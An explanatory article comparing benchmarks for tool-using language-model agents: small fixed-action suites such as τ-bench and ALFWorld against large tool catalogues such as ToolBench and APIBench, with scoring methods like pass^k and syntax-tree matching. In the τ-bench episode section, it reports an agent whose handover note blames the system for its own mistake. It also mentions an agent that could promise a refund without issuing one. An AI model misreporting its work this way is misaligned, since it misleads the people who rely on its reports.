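# Benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents: small action sets, large tool catalogues, and the gap between them

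## What does a tool-use benchmark consist of, and how do benchmarks differ?

A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method for scoring attempts, that measures how well a language-model agent gets work done by calling tools. A language model by itself only produces text. It can explain how to cancel an order, but it can't cancel one because it has no connection to the shop's records. An agent is a language model plus a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, that carries out the model's requests in other software and returns the results. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) divides agents into the same two parts. According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent evaluation tests the model and the harness working together, so a leaderboard score reflects both, not the model alone.

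A tool is a function with a name, a description and arguments of declared types, such as text or numbers. Some tools only read data, such as one that looks up an order, while others write data, such as one that issues a refund.

### How one tool call works

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tool definitions. The model replies with a call containing a tool's name and values for its arguments. The application, rather than the model, then runs the code and sends the output back. In the last step, the model either writes its final answer or makes another call.

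Unless a model's training covered a tool, its only information about the tool is the definition, which contains a name, a description, and a schema (a formal list of the arguments and their types). OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the tool correctly from the same text.

A model that can format a request becomes an agent when it can also choose, at the last step, whether to answer or call again. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace the usual loop to ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of what the action returned. Each observation is added to the text the model uses to decide what to do next.

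Take an online shop whose agent handles customer requests with fifteen tools. A customer has ordered a lamp, a kettle and a rug, none of which has shipped yet. She wants to cancel the lamp, keep the rest, and have the money back on the card she paid with. A correct solution might run to five calls:

| Call | What comes back |
|---|---|
| `find_customer(email="ana@example.com")` | customer `C-208` |
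| `list_orders(customer_id="C-208")` | one open order, `O-5513` |
| `get_order(order_id="O-5513")` | lamp `I-1` at 40.00, kettle `I-2` at 25.00, rug `I-3` at 60.00; paid with `card-77` |
| `cancel_item(order_id="O-5513", item_id="I-1")` | lamp cancelled, two items still open |
| `refund(order_id="O-5513", amount=40.00, payment_method_id="card-77")` | refund recorded |

The first three calls read and the last two write. This shop is invented, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets similar tasks. In one, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle, and the correct solution changes the database exactly once, by calling `return_delivered_order_items` with the right order number, item number and card.

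### Task, tools, environment, grader

A benchmark item based on the lamp request has four parts: the request itself, a definition of success, the tools and the environment. The request and the definition of success together make up the task. The tools are the fifteen functions, and the environment is what they act on, here the shop's tables of customers, orders and payments.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish tools from environment in *The Tool Decathlon*, a benchmark better known as Toolathlon, because the same request with the same tools can be easy or hard depending on what the environment contains. Their example compares a folder containing one relevant file with a folder that mixes useful and useless files. In the shop, the lamp task gets harder if the customer has two open orders that each include a lamp.

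The fourth part is the grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program, another language model or a person. Anthropic distinguishes between the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and called, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database. A shop agent could promise a refund without ever calling `refund`, and a grader that checked only the closing message might pass it.

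### Four properties on which benchmarks differ

Benchmarks with all four parts still measure different things. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, compare them by the number of tools, the length of the task, whether outcomes are deterministic, and whether each task has a grounded definition of success. They set the cut-off for a large tool set at 1,000 tools and for a long task at ten steps.

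Counting tools is a rough stand-in for the size of the action space, which is everything the agent can do at one step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write it as

$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{U}) \cup \{\text{Finish}(y)\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ the arguments they accept, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ the act of stopping with answer $y$. An action is a tool together with its arguments, so the number of possible calls is the sum, over all tools, of the ways to fill in each one.

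That sum grows quickly. The retail part of τ-bench has only 15 tools, but its database holds 1,000 orders. If each order contained three items, there would be seven non-empty selections of items to return. If each customer also had two payment methods on file, `return_delivered_order_items` alone would allow 1,000 × 7 × 2 = 14,000 calls that match an order with its own items and one of its owner's payment methods. In the lamp example, there are 12,500 possible refund amounts up to the order's total of 125.00, and only one is correct.

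These figures overstate the difficulty, because the agent mostly copies identifiers from earlier results rather than weighing 14,000 options. Still, they show that two benchmarks with fifteen tools each can pose very different problems, depending on how much the agent must fill in. OpenAI advises developers to leave out any argument that the application already knows, which shrinks the action space without removing any tools.

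The second property, horizon, is the number of dependent steps a task needs. In the lamp task, the refund needs a card identifier that only `get_order` returns, and `get_order` needs an order number from the call before it. A request for the weather in five cities also takes five calls, but none depends on another, so an agent could make them in any order or all at once. Dependence also makes long tasks branch. Even ignoring arguments, there are 15⁵, or about 760,000, possible sequences of five tool choices with 15 tools, and 10¹⁵ with 1,000 tools.

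Horizon figures need to specify whether they count turns or calls, since some models can issue several calls in a single turn. Li and colleagues compare benchmarks by the average number of tool-calling turns Claude-4-Sonnet took on each. It averaged 1.7 turns on ACEBench, a function-calling suite, and 26.8 on Toolathlon. The newer Claude-4.5-Sonnet averaged 20.2 on the same Toolathlon tasks, so a turn count depends on the model as well as the task. At the long end of the range, Xu and colleagues list UltraHorizon, whose attempts average more than 400 tool calls.

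A benchmark can also have many steps without testing a long task. Yehudai and colleagues distinguish dynamic environments, which change as the agent acts, from static ones, where the agent predicts the next action from a recording. In a static version of the lamp task, an agent that chose the kettle at step four would face step five as if it had chosen the lamp, so it would lose only one point for the mistake.

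An outcome is deterministic if the same call in the same state always returns the same result. Xu and colleagues' notation makes this precise. Executing tool $d$ with arguments $u$ in state $s$ gives feedback $f$ and a new state $s'$:

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

Determinism means that $d$, $u$ and $s$ fix both $f$ and $s'$. A benchmark can be only partly deterministic. In τ-bench, the database is ordinary Python code and behaves the same way every time, but a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently on each run.

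Where results vary, a failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the agent may have done nothing wrong. Some designers accept that cost for the sake of realism. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, run their tasks against live services that return rate limits and temporary errors, since agents in real use meet those too. (Even with perfectly deterministic tools, the agent's own output varies between runs, so evaluators usually run each task several times.)

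Grounding gives a task a defined starting state and correct result. For the lamp, the starting state is the database with three open items and no refunds. The correct result is the same database with the lamp cancelled and 40.00 returned to `card-77`. A program can compare the agent's final database with the correct one without checking the steps the agent took. An agent that correctly guessed the order number from the customer's message and skipped two lookups would pass.

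Grounding a task requires work on its wording as well as on the database. If the customer asked only for "a refund", store credit might be a reasonable answer, and no single final state would be correct. Yao and colleagues had this problem with payment methods, so they rewrote their customers' instructions until each task allowed one outcome. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked all those with few or no successes for remaining ambiguities.

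### Tools in the catalogue, tools on show, tools in use

Papers tend to emphasize one tool count, usually the size of the catalogue, which contains all the tools in the benchmark. The numbers of exposed and needed tools matter at least as much. Exposed tools are those whose descriptions the agent sees during one task, and needed tools are those a correct solution calls. An exposed tool that is not needed is a distractor.

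MCP-Atlas gives all three figures. Its catalogue has 220 tools, and each task exposes between 6 and 37 of them (15.2 on average) and requires between 2 and 8 (4.1 on average). The other exposed tools, about eleven on average, are distractors, which Bandi and colleagues draw from similar categories so that they look plausible. In the shop example, a tool named `issue_store_credit` would be a good distractor.

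A task can take more calls than it needs tools, because the agent may call the same tool several times. The reference trajectories in MCP-Atlas, which are the sequences of calls recorded as correct solutions, average 9.8 steps, more than twice the number of tools needed. If the lamp customer wanted one item cancelled in each of three orders, the task would need the same five tools but eleven calls.

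How two benchmarks compare in size can depend on which of these counts is used. Xu and colleagues' survey lists 28 tools for τ-bench, 15 for a shop and 13 for an airline, but an agent serving a shop customer works with only the 15. MCP-Atlas's catalogue is about eight times the size of τ-bench's, yet the agent sees the same number of tools in an average MCP-Atlas task as in τ-bench's shop.

Toolathlon has 604 tools across 32 applications. Each task loads fewer than ten applications but includes every tool in them. Applications have about 19 tools on average, so a task that loads four would give the agent roughly 75 tools.

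Developers outside research make the same distinction because tool descriptions take up room in the model's input. OpenAI recommends starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions available and leaving the rest for the model to find through a search tool. An agent with access to thousands of tools may therefore have only a few in its input at a time, and which ones depends on how well the search works.

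### The Model Context Protocol

Many recent benchmarks get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications offer tools to language models. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced it in 2024. An application that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. A client program requests the server's list of tools, receives a name, description and input schema for each, and can then call any of them. Without a standard, every pairing of an agent with an application needs its own connection. Hu and colleagues point out that the work grows linearly with the number of tools and agents when they share a standard.

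The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The protocol's July 2026 version removed sessions, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A server that manages shopping baskets, for example, instead returns a `basket_id`, which the model must pass correctly as an extra argument in every later call.

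The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives benchmark builders a ready supply of real tools, but other people maintain those tools. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each server they use.

### Two families

The lamp request could appear in two very different benchmarks. In one, the agent has the shop's fifteen tools and works through the whole request, and a program compares the records at the end. In the other, the agent has a catalogue of several thousand tools from unrelated services. The benchmark either gives it a point for picking `cancel_item` or has a language model grade its attempt.

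Wei and colleagues, who built SLATE to try to combine the two designs, describe the division most explicitly. They argue that benchmarks with a few dozen predefined actions allow controlled tests of whole tasks but lack scale, while the large tool-selection suites have scale but no adequate test of whether a long task was completed correctly. Xu and colleagues' survey lists 28 tools for τ-bench and 34 for ToolSandbox, compared with 3,451 for ToolBench and more than 16,000 for StableToolBench.

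If the claim holds, a high score in either family does not establish that an agent can finish a long job with a large catalogue to choose from. Some benchmarks fall between the two families, however. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, has 457 tools and checks the final state of its databases. Toolathlon has 604 tools and a checking script for every task. Both have more than a few dozen tools but fewer than 1,000. Whether they contradict the claim depends on how many tools qualify as large scale, and on whether one counts the whole catalogue or only the tools an agent sees.

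## What do benchmarks with a small, fixed set of actions test?

Benchmarks with small action sets are older than tool calling. The first ones came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for reaching a goal. The designer of a simulated world in that field usually decides in advance which actions the agent can take.

### Household commands and a simulated shop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a household robot simulator into a text game. The agent reads a description of a room and types one of 11 commands: `goto`, `take`, `put`, `open`, `close`, `toggle`, `heat`, `cool`, `clean`, `inventory` and `examine`. To put a hot mug on the coffee table, it has to find a mug, take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to the table and put it down. That takes six commands if the mug is in the first place the agent looks, and many more if it has to open every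 cupboard. During training, an episode ended after 50 steps.

The simulator stores each room as a list of facts, such as "the mug is in the microwave" and "the microwave is closed", and every command changes those facts by fixed rules, so a program can check whether the task succeeded. Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial-credit score that counts the conditions an agent met. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts a cold one there gets a third of the credit. Their agent, a small network trained to imitate a rule-based expert, completed 40% of the text tasks in rooms it had trained in and 35% in new ones.

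Most of the eleven commands have blanks for objects and places. Shridhar and colleagues considered giving the agent a list of all the filled-in commands but dropped the idea, because there were sometimes thousands at a single step. Learning by trial and error also failed, because the agent almost never did anything that could earn a reward. They estimated the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Today's language models write valid commands without trouble, and researchers still use the benchmark. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, lists ten commands in the model's instructions.

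*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has even fewer actions and a far bigger world. It simulates a shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon, where an agent can only search for text or choose a button on the page. Each task is a written request for a product, and the episode ends when the agent presses "Buy". Human experts took 11.3 steps on average and once took 114.

The score depends on how well the purchase fits the request:

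$$r = t \cdot \frac{M + p}{N + 1}$$

$N$ is the number of attributes and options the shopper asked for, and $M$ is how many of them the agent's purchase has. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't, and the factor $t$ lowers the score if the agent bought the wrong kind of product. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It has two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit, so an agent that gets everything right except the colour scores 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as a success.

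The average score and the success rate can differ widely. A crude program that pasted the whole request into the search box and bought the first result had an average score of 45.6 out of 100, but succeeded on only 9.6% of requests. The best of the trained agents succeeded on about 29%, and human experts on 59.6%.

To find out what made the task hard, Yao, Chen and colleagues kept the crude program's searches but replaced its choices with a procedure that tried every product in the results, with every combination of options, and bought the highest-scoring one. The success rate rose from 9.6% to 85.4%. The search results had usually included a suitable product. The hard part was recognizing it and picking the right size and colour, so an agent could know when to search and when to choose and still fail most of the time.

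### An episode of τ-bench

In ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent has the whole request from the start, but in τ-bench it has to learn the request by asking a customer, and a written policy limits what it may do. Seven of the 15 retail tools change the database, as do six of the 13 airline tools. An episode allows at most 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer.

Yao and colleagues publish one retail episode in full. In it, GPT-4 plays the customer, Yusuf Rossi, from instructions that the agent can't see. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he'll take one with no lighting. The instructions also describe him as wanting everything dealt with in one go.

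The policy is several pages long. The agent must first identify the customer, even if the customer supplies a user ID. Before changing anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Each order allows only one exchange, so the agent must find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the exchange tool.

Rossi opens by saying that he wants to make "a couple of exchanges". He won't give his email address, so the agent, which runs on GPT-4o, looks him up by name and postcode. It then makes these calls:

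| Call | What comes back |
|---|---|
| `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | customer `yusuf_rossi_9620` |
| `get_order_details` | a delivered order of five items, including the keyboard and the thermostat |
| `get_product_details`, for keyboards | the model he wants is out of stock; the one without lighting is available |
| `exchange_delivered_order_items`, with the keyboard only | order status becomes "exchange requested" |
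| `get_product_details`, for thermostats | one suitable model in stock |
| `exchange_delivered_order_items`, with the thermostat | error: the order no longer counts as delivered |
| `transfer_to_human_agents` | transfer successful |

The agent makes its mistake in the fourth call. Rossi has confirmed the keyboard exchange, and the agent calls the right tool with valid arguments. But Rossi had mentioned a couple of exchanges, and the agent should have asked about the other one first. Because it didn't, the thermostat can no longer be exchanged. In its handover note to a human colleague, the agent blames the system and reports that the order was in fact delivered.

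A program then compares the final database with a target database. The target has a single exchange covering both items, but the final database has an exchange for the keyboard only, so the episode scores zero.

Some tasks have a second check, which tests what the agent told the customer. In the water-bottle task, the customer also wants to know how much money he could save in each of two ways, so the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check is scored 0 or 1, and the total score is the product of the two.

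Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass both checks and still break the policy. For example, if it returned the bottle before the user said yes, the database would be the same.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail failures that were the agent's fault. In 55% of them, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. Another 25% were wrong decisions like the one in Rossi's case, and in 19% the agent completed only part of a request. The analysis has no category for failing to find the right tool among the fifteen.

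The policy mattered much more for airline tasks than for retail tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed it from GPT-4o's instructions, the retail success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, presumably because common sense covers most of what a shop does. The airline rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, since an agent can't guess rules such as how many free bags a silver member gets in basic economy. The airline score therefore partly measures how well an agent reads the policy, and adding more tools would not change that.

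### Passing every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that succeeds every time, and an average success rate can hide how far an agent is from that. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates of pass^k and of the older pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, are

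$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts, and in 15 of them both succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. For four attempts it is 15/70, or 21%. Pass@2, by contrast, is 27/28, or 96%, since only one pair contains both failures. The same eight attempts can make the agent look nearly perfect or quite unreliable.

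Pass^k also distinguishes agents with the same average success rate. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and another solves every task half the time, both have a pass^1 of 50%. At k = 8, the first still scores 50%, while the second drops to 0.4%. A business could use the first agent by sending the requests it can't solve to people. The second would be much harder to use because it could fail on any request.

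GPT-4o was between the two, with a pass^1 of about 61% on retail tasks and a pass^8 of around 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So it solved some tasks almost every time and was inconsistent on others.

Later designers have raised k. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades agents on the records they leave behind and tests whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would manage this only 12% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would manage it 82% of the time.

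### Letting the customer act

Rossi could only talk to the agent, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work, because only they can reach the phone or the router. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone. If mobile data isn't working, the agent can turn on roaming for the line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to work out that airplane mode might be the problem, ask the customer about it, and wait for an answer.

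A generator builds the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a test that shows whether the phone works again. The generator combines faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Because the faults are separate pieces of code, the generator can verify each task by running the fixes and checking that the tests pass only after the last fix. The average task about picture messages takes six actions, and the longest takes twelve.

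In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. To find out why telecom was so much harder than retail, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent the customer's tools and a written summary of the problem. Success rates in the normal version were lower than in this solo version, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

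In that comparison, the agent did better working alone with 43 tools than guiding a person through a repair with 13. The written summary surely helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more tools. Still, guiding a person was clearly a bigger obstacle for these models than choosing among thirty extra tools.

Both models did worse on longer tasks in both versions. With a customer, their success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. They did better overall without a customer, but the advantage shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20 as the tasks got longer.

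### Towards larger action spaces

Two benchmarks from 2024 kept the checkable tasks but made the environment behind the tools more complicated. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) focused on tools that depend on each other through a shared state. For example, a call to send a text message might fail because the phone's mobile service is off, which the request doesn't mention. The agent has to infer from the error that it needs to use another tool first. Lu and colleagues found that even the best models of the time had difficulty with such dependencies and with requests that lacked some necessary information.

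ToolSandbox grades by milestones, which are events that must happen during a task or at its end, whatever route the agent takes. In the text-message example, one milestone could be turning on mobile service and a later one sending the message. An agent that turned on mobile service but didn't send the message would get some credit, while under τ-bench it would get none. ToolSandbox is still a small benchmark, with 34 tools.

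AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, has 457 APIs. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, and fills them with the records of about 100 invented people. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models that uses AppWorld as a test, those records fill 370,000 rows across 101 database tables. The 750 tasks involve an average of 1.8 apps each.

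AppWorld agents also differ in that they write Python programs to call the tools, averaging about 50 lines per task. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), another paper with experiments on AppWorld, reports that tasks use 9.5 tools on average and at most 26, and that some calls take the results of others as inputs. Code can contain loops, so an agent that has to pay back twelve friends can make all twelve calls in one turn. This gives the agent fewer chances to lose track partway through, but a mistake inside the loop would repeat in all twelve calls.

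One of AppWorld's two helper apps, ApiDocs, contains the tools' documentation, which the agent can look up as it works. Part of the test set uses apps that don't appear in the training tasks, so an agent can't rely on memorizing their tools. This is close to the problem posed by large catalogues. The main difference is that AppWorld's apps have familiar names and clear purposes, so an agent that needs to send an email has a good idea of where to look.

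### Do the scores still separate the best models?

The telecom tasks now leave little room for improvement. *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL* (January 2026) reports a pass^1 of 98.3% on them, or about two failures per run of 114 tasks. GPT-4.1 had scored 34% seven months earlier. The same paper reports 73.0% on the airline tasks and describes its results as matching or exceeding those of frontier models.

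The model reached that result through training on generated tasks. A system of cooperating language models generated customer conversations with tool calls and, for each conversation, a small program that checks whether the agent succeeded. The researchers first trained the simulated customer on these conversations. They then had the agent attempt each task several times and reinforced the attempts that did better than the group's average.

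A small, fixed action set makes this kind of training easier, because only a limited number of things can go wrong with 13 tools and one policy document, and a generator can produce as many variations as anyone wants. An agent trained this way would probably be good at telecom support. But a telecom score of 98% after such training is weak evidence of how the same model would do in an insurance office with different tools and rules.

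The airline tasks leave more room for improvement, but there are only 50 of them. Each is worth two percentage points, and at a success rate of 73% the standard error is about six points. A four-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another, especially since some of the remaining failures come from faulty answer keys and from simulated customers who behave differently from one run to the next.

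*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, tested 16 systems on 555 customer-relations tasks in nine business domains. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the agent's calls, their order, its reply, the records it should have changed and the records it should have left alone. An agent passes only if it meets every check. This closes the gap that Yao and colleagues noticed in τ-bench, at least for rules written as checks. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. The best systems again had similar overall success rates, but they differed sharply in cost and in how reliable they were from one domain to another.

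These benchmarks can still separate strong agents from mediocre ones, but the average success rate no longer ranks the strongest agents well. Repeated runs may rank them better, because they can reveal differences between agents with the same single-run average. If the telecom agent with the 98.3% success rate were equally likely to fail every task, it would succeed on all twenty attempts at a task only 71% of the time. If it always failed the same two tasks and never failed the others, the figure would be 98%.

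### A command line is one tool

Benchmarks with few tools can still be hard, and the command line is a strong example. An agent working in a terminal may have a single tool, whose only argument is the text of a command. In the notation for action spaces, $\mathcal{D}$ has one member and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every string the agent could type. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ strings of 20 printable characters. Most strings are nonsense, but the longer ones include programs for anything a computer can do.

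*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting for 46 long tasks. In most of them, the agent has to repair a broken project. Tasks include fixing a robot's mapping software, finding extreme weather in climate data and reconstructing the numbers behind a scientific figure. Runs averaged 239 episodes (rounds of reading the screen and sending commands) and 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For comparison, a τ-bench agent gets at most 30 actions.

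With tasks this long, a plain pass or fail would discard a lot of information, so the grader divides each task into subtasks and takes a weighted average of their scores:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k r_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95. With five equally weighted subtasks, an agent that completed four and got 0.6 on the fifth would score 0.92 and fail. Most of the weight is on hidden tests with harder inputs than the agent has seen, such as rotated images or files with renamed fields, so a repair that works only on the visible examples scores low.

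Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, solving 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%), nine of them perfectly. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each, and the 17 models averaged 6.4%. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and another 90 came close, with scores between 0.75 and 0.95. The group included no Claude models, so 28.3% may not be the best score a model could have achieved in October 2026.

The score depends partly on speed, because each run had a limit of 90 minutes. A slow model that was still working towards a solution when time ran out would count as a failure. MiniMax M3 averaged 90.0 minutes per task, so practically all of its runs used the full time, while Grok 4.5 averaged 75 minutes. Li, Li and colleagues also saw agents stop too early because they hadn't properly checked whether their work was finished, a problem that more time would not have fixed.

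They also made the tasks hard on purpose, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on them and adjusting the designs until the tasks were challenging but still possible. They kept 46 of 120 candidates. The tasks require specialist knowledge as well as sustained work, and the results don't show how much each contributes to the failures. But the results do show that a benchmark can be hard even with only one tool.

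A terminal agent faces something like a large catalogue, since a typical system has hundreds of installed programs, each with its own options. But most of the common ones, such as `grep` and `git`, appear many times in the model's training data, so it doesn't need descriptions of them. An agent with several thousand unfamiliar business tools has to rely on their names and descriptions alone.

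## What do the large tool-selection suites test?

The large suites mostly test whether a model can pick a suitable tool from unfamiliar descriptions and write a valid call to it. Their builders collect or generate the tool descriptions, write queries that the tools could handle, and record which tools, and sometimes which arguments, each query needs.

The builder of a suite usually starts with a tool and then creates requests for it, whereas a real shop starts with a customer's request and has to find the right tool. To add `cancel_item`, the builder could show its description to a language model and ask for ten requests it would handle, such as "I ordered a lamp but I've changed my mind." Labelling these requests takes almost no work because the builder already knows the correct tool. But a request written to fit a description probably fits it better than a real one would. A customer who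 writes "the lamp was a mistake, please sort it out" might want a cancellation, an exchange or a refund.

### The catalogues of 2023 and 2024

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first large catalogues, APIBench, which has 1,645 APIs from three websites where developers share machine-learning models. An API is a function that one program offers to others, so each one counts as a tool. GPT-4 wrote ten questions per API, with instructions not to reveal the API's name. Each question takes a single call, which loads a suitable model, such as one that transcribes speech. Without documentation, GPT-4 correctly answered 38.7% of the questions about one of the sites, Torch Hub. In another 36.6% of its answers, it called something that didn't exist. A program scored the calls by comparing their text with the recorded answers, without running them.

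*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does run its tools, and the work this took kept it small. Engineers spent 98 person-days writing 73 working APIs. Annotators then wrote 400 test dialogues at about 8 dollars each, and 314 were good enough to keep. A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotators' call and returns the same result. To keep results repeatable, the engineers saved the output of search engines and other outside sources at one point in time and built it into the tools.

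API-Bank tests models on 73 APIs. Another 2,138 occur only in its training data, which brings the paper's total to 2,211. Language models invented these training APIs and made up their outputs, for about 10 cents per dialogue. When Li and colleagues compare API-Bank with other benchmarks, they give its size as 2,138, which a reader could easily mistake for the number of tools in the test. In 214 of the 314 test dialogues, the model doesn't have to search the 73 test APIs, because it starts with the descriptions it needs.

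*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToolBench, a benchmark with 16,464 APIs. Writing that many at API-Bank's pace would take one engineer almost 90 years, but Qin and colleagues used services that other people already ran. They started with 53,190 APIs on RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and removed those that returned errors or were otherwise unreliable. The remaining 16,464 belong to 3,451 services. *ToolLLM* calls each service a tool, so surveys sometimes give one number and sometimes the other for essentially the same catalogue.

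ChatGPT then wrote nearly 200,000 queries. Some needed only one service. For the others, Qin and colleagues picked two to five services from the same category or collection, and at most three APIs from each, because services picked at random rarely make sense together in one request.

ChatGPT looked for a solution to each query by trying calls on the real services. It could abandon an unpromising path and go back to try another, which raised its pass rate in tests from 35.3% to 63.8%. Going back is harmless when the calls only look things up, but an agent in the lamp shop that had refunded the wrong amount couldn't return to the step before. The method therefore suits ToolBench better than it would suit a business where the agent has to change records.

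ToolBench's main test gave models only the few APIs that ChatGPT had been given when it wrote the query, at most 15 for queries with several services, rather than the whole catalogue. Only one model, which Qin and colleagues had trained, was also tested with a search program that chose five APIs from the whole catalogue. Its pass rate was 67.3% with the search program and 66.7% with the original APIs. Qin and colleagues think the search program sometimes found better APIs. ChatGPT graded both tests, so the result also depends on how well ChatGPT recognizes a finished task.

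MetaTool, which Huang and colleagues released in 2023, tests how models choose tools but not how they call them. It contains 21,127 queries, according to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026). Researchers often use two smaller sets. One has 1,040 queries and tests whether a model recognizes that it needs a tool, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). The other has 4,287 queries and tests which tool the model picks. It covers 199 tools, but each query has about ten candidates, according to *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026).

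*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes the four kinds of selection queries. In 995 queries, the candidates have similar purposes, such as a Sudoku tool and a tic-tac-toe tool. Another 1,800 depend on who is asking, for example a student or a software engineer, and 497 need more than one tool. In the remaining 995, none of the candidates fits and the model should point that out. A model that always picks a tool would get all of these wrong, however well it understood the descriptions.

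UltraTool, introduced in *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024), uses complex real-world queries to test six abilities that cover planning and tool creation as well as tool use. For planning, the model writes a plan in ordinary language. For tool creation, a model in the lamp shop might have to notice that no function can cancel a single item and describe the missing function. Most other suites are designed on the assumption that the right tool exists.

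### Scoring a single call

Suppose a suite contains the fourth step of the lamp task, and the recorded answer is `cancel_item(order_id="O-5513", item_id="I-1")`. A model picks the kettle by mistake and writes `cancel_item(order_id="O-5513", item_id="I-2")`. Whether this is a good answer depends on the score:

| Score | What it compares | Result for the mistaken call |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | whether the model used a tool when it needed one | correct |
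| Tool match | the name of the function | correct |
| Argument match | the value of each argument | one of two correct |
| Syntax-tree match | the function and its arguments together | wrong |

A checker turns each of the two calls into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structure that a programming language builds when it reads code. The function is at the top of the tree, and each argument is a branch with a name and a value. Comparing trees instead of plain text allows a correct call to pass even if its spacing or the order of its named arguments is different. BFCL's checker also requires the right types, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points out, so a refund amount written as text instead of a number would fail.

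Even so, a call can pass a syntax test and do the wrong thing. In APIBench, Patil and colleagues chose which arguments to compare for each API and skipped optional ones. Imagine that the shop has a function `refund_item`, in which `item_id` is optional because leaving it out refunds the whole order. For the lamp, the recorded answer would be `refund_item(order_id="O-5513", item_id="I-1")`. Under APIBench's rule, this call would pass too:

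`refund_item(order_id="O-5513", item_id="I-2")`

The function and the order number match, but the customer gets 25.00 back for a kettle that she wants to keep.

A checker that compared every argument would catch this mistake but miss others. Suppose `refund_item` identified items by their position in the order, and the recorded answer for the lamp was `position=1`. If cancelling the lamp removes it from the list, the kettle moves up to position 1 before the refund. A model that writes the recorded call would then refund the kettle instead of the lamp. The recorded answer has the same fault, which could go unnoticed for years because the test never runs either call.

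Syntax tests can also mark a good answer wrong. Patil and colleagues mention that more than 40 of the models in their catalogue could classify an image. If a question leaves the choice open, the recorded answer is one of several that would work, and an agent that picks another gets no credit.

### BFCL from single calls to agents

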